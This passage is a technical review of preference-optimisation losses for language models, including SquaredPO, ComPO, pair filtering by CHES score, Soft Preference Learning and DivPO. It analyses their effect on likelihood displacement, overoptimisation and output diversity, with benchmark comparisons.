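For their SquaredPO loss, Pipano and colleagues replace the function $t\log t$ in the KL penalty with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t = 1$. In the loss, each log-ratio $h$ becomes $h\,e^{-h}$. This is equivalent to dividing beta, separately for each response, by the ratio of the response's current probability to its reference probability.

Pipano and colleagues argue that this adaptive beta counteracts displacement because it rises when a preferred response becomes less likely. But it also rises for dispreferred responses, and does so faster. The push on a response is now proportional to $(1-h)\,e^{-h}$. If the preferred response is at its reference likelihood and the dispreferred one has lost 2 nats, the relative strengths are 1 for the preferred response and 22 for the dispreferred one. This shifts the balance toward the dispreferred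 response, the opposite of what DPO-Shift does.

The SquaredPO loss can even be lower for a displaced policy. In an earlier example, two policies had the same margin of 4.6 nats, but one doubled the preferred response's probability and the other cut it to a third. At a beta of 0.01, the loss is 0.13 for the first policy and nearly zero for the second. This doesn't contradict the theory, since Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary for preventing displacement, not that it is sufficient.

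A better explanation for SquaredPO's results is that training on a pair soon stops. When the preferred response is at its reference likelihood and the dispreferred one is 6 nats below its own, SquaredPO's sigmoid weight is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, while DPO's is 0.49 with the same beta of 0.01. DPO's weight would fall that low only at a margin of about 2,400 nats.

The main experiment fits this explanation. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on Reddit summaries, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. GPT-4 then compared 512 summaries from each model with those from the model before this training. The table includes χPO, the loss with the added chi-squared penalty.

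| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO clearly prevented overoptimisation, but it scored at most one point above the 50% that an unchanged model would score in every row. Stopping DPO after one epoch did at least as well. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, so a smaller beta might allow it to learn more.

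Displacement was milder under SquaredPO, though preferred responses still lost likelihood on average. Pipano and colleagues also found that, among preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The steady fall under DPO is expected with a beta of 0.01, because the sigmoid weight hardly shrinks at that value. The two methods performed almost equally on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench after one epoch.

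Another method, ComPO, updates the model without using the gradient of the DPO loss. Chen, Chen and colleagues introduced it at a conference in 2025 and extended it in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026). They make small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer and check whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. The update moves the weights towards the changes that do both and away from the rest. They apply ComPO to pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference policy, after training on the other pairs with ordinary DPO.

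Some changes pass both tests unless $g_w$ and $g_l$ point in exactly the same direction. For small random changes, the share that passes is the angle between the gradients divided by 360 degrees. This share is 25% when the gradients are at right angles and 10% when their cosine is 0.8. Pairs of similar responses are therefore harder, but not impossible, to learn from.

Chen and colleagues checked the likelihoods of one pair for each of two models, in three trials per step size. No preferred response became less likely, but the changes were tiny. In one Llama-3-8B-Instruct trial, the preferred response gained 0.03 nats and the dispreferred one lost 0.11. Restricting training to the output layer may also explain part of the result, because a single-token preferred response can't lose likelihood under DPO if only the unembeddings change. A DPO run restricted to the same layer would show whether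 the random search is needed.

Benchmark results were better than those tiny changes would suggest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.6% with DPO to 35.8% with ComPO added. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it rose from 24.1% to 26.2%, but 26.2% matches the best of five runs reported elsewhere in the paper. Those runs averaged 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the typical gain was about one point. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the Mistral model's score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%.

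Chen and colleagues also tried limiting drift by taking smaller steps when the model's own samples had moved far from the reference. For Gemma-3-4B-it, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 40.0% to 42.1%, and replaying batches that had passed the tests raised it slightly further. The step-size rule uses a per-token average of log-ratios, so the paper's guarantee about the KL divergence doesn't cover it.

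### Choosing pairs instead of changing the loss

If similar responses cause displacement, a developer can keep the loss unchanged and remove the pairs most likely to cause it. Razin and colleagues tested this in their refusal experiment, where DPO on the full data had more than halved the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ranked the pairs by length-normalised CHES score and kept the 5% with the lowest scores, or about 18 of some 370 pairs. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates, and raised them more than training on all the data with an added supervised term. The benefit held when they kept up to about 15% of the pairs.

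A smaller dataset could explain why the damage was smaller, but not why refusals became more common. The supervised term acts directly on the likelihood of the preferred refusals, but filtering produced better behaviour even though it left those likelihoods lower than before training. Which other responses an update affects therefore seems to matter more than how likely the preferred response remains. The human-labelled pairs also support choosing data carefully, since ordinary DPO caused no displacement on them.

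The choice of similarity measure matters. Chen and colleagues removed the pairs whose responses differed by at most 3 nats in log probability under the reference policy, then ran DPO on the rest. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.1% when trained on all the data, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.9%, compared with 32.6%. Responses with similar total likelihoods can differ in content. For example, a long, fluent refusal could have the same log probability as a shorter but less predictable recipe.

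Razin and colleagues had to discard at least 85% of their data to get the full benefit of filtering. That was reasonable because most of their pairs contained two refusals, and the difference between two refusals carried little information about whether to refuse. But in a dataset for teaching style or careful reasoning, a small difference between similar responses may be what the developer wants the model to learn. The refusal experiment used two fairly small models and one narrow set of requests, so it doesn't show how much a general dataset would lose.

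### Losses and pairs designed for diversity

Slocum and colleagues designed their loss, called Soft Preference Learning, to remove the amplification of majority preferences. It replaces the single beta with two coefficients:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight on entropy, and $\beta$ sets the weight on text that is likely under the reference policy. The loss is the same as DPO when $\alpha = \beta$. If 80% of people prefer the first of two responses, and the reference policy gives both the same probability, the optimal policy's odds of producing the first rather than the second are $4^{1/\alpha}$ to one. These odds fall from about a million to one at $\alpha = 0.1$ to about 1,000 to one at $\alpha = 0.2$, and to 4 to one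 at $\alpha = 1$.

The drawback comes from the other part of the optimum, where the reference probability is raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, a string that was a million times less likely than another under the reference becomes only a thousand times less likely, before accounting for rewards. Bad strings are so numerous that a large $\alpha$ can bring back broken text. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high values of $\alpha$ and that a middle setting worked best.

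Slocum and colleagues describe the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ as a temperature on whole responses. It keeps complete responses in the same order of likelihood, whereas ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately and can change which complete response is most likely. They report a better balance between variety and quality than DPO achieves at a higher sampling temperature, and higher accuracy on hard mathematics problems when the model gets several attempts. The varied doctor stories described earlier came from a model trained with $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$.

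Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps a standard preference loss but changes how it chooses training pairs. From a pool of responses to each prompt, scored for quality, it takes a rare high-scoring response as the preferred one and a common low-scoring response as the dispreferred one. This reverses the effect of typicality bias, since the pairs favour unfamiliar text as long as it scores well.

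DivPO might also reduce squeezing, because it lowers the probability of responses that the model often gives. In the softmax example, lowering the most likely token made all the others more likely. Experiments could test whether DivPO has this effect on long responses, where shared parameters make the effect harder to predict.

### Whether one repair helps or harms the other outcome

The papers that repair displacement and those that repair diversity rarely measure both. The table lists what each group tested.

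| Repair | Displacement | Quality | Variety of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Shift | reduced | better than DPO in its developers' tests | not measured |
| Gate-DPO | reversed | judged on 30 prompts | not measured |
| ACPO | preferred rewards stayed higher | fewer hallucinated objects | not measured |
| SquaredPO | reduced | no decline over four epochs | not measured |
| ComPO | checked on one pair per model | mostly higher win rates | not measured |
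| CHES filtering | reduced | more refusals | not measured |
| Soft Preference Learning | not measured | better balance with variety | increased |

Without joint measurements, one has to reason from the formulas and from experiments on unmodified losses. Keeping preferred responses from becoming less likely doesn't prevent collapse. In the first table of constructed policies, policy A would pass every test for displacement because it tripled the preferred response's probability to 0.90, but it left almost no probability for other good answers. Policy B, which moved probability from the preferred response to good paraphrases, would incur DPOP's penalty.

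A coefficient below 1 on the dispreferred response could also narrow outputs in another way. Under DPO-Shift, the loss falls if both responses in a pair become more likely by the same amount, because the preferred one counts for more. The model can therefore lower the loss by memorising both texts. This lowers the loss only slightly with a coefficient of 0.95, but much more with a Gate-DPO coefficient of 0.1. Whether the model does this in practice depends on how long it is trained, and Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six epochs.

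Their own measurements are somewhat reassuring. Unrelated responses kept far more of their probability under gating. DPO had also raised the likelihood of the model's top choices by about 6 nats, and gating reduced this increase. But measuring a fixed list of unrelated responses is a poor substitute for sampling from the model, because a model could preserve the tiny probability of irrelevant text and still give the same answer every time.

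The closest thing to a joint measurement comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that higher preferred likelihoods were associated with less varied wording. Their runs used unmodified losses, so the result doesn't show the effect of a repair. It suggests, though, that anyone who adds a supervised term or a floor should also check diversity.

In the other direction, Soft Preference Learning can't fix displacement within a single pair. Its gradient is

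$$-\alpha\,\sigma(-z)\,\big(g_w - g_l\big)$$

where $z$ is the quantity inside the sigmoid in the loss. The two pushes have equal strength, as in DPO, so whether a small step makes the preferred response more or less likely doesn't depend on $\alpha$. What changes is the weight of each pair. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training, a pair in which the reference favours the dispreferred response by 10 nats has a weight of 0.73, and a pair with the opposite gap has 0.27. In DPO both start at 0.5. The new weights could increase or reduce displacement across a dataset, depending on which pairs interfere with one another.

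Most of the favourable results come from the methods' own developers, but two other teams used DPO-Shift as a baseline. It raised the log-probability of preferred responses by only 1.3 nats relative to DPO on Pythia-410M, and it improved hallucination scores for one of two InternVL3 models. Neither team tried to optimise its performance, and a lower coefficient might have worked better. Outside teams have also tested IPO and χPO. Both limited the damage from DPO in most of these tests, though IPO did worse than DPO on hallucinated objects with the smaller InternVL3 model.
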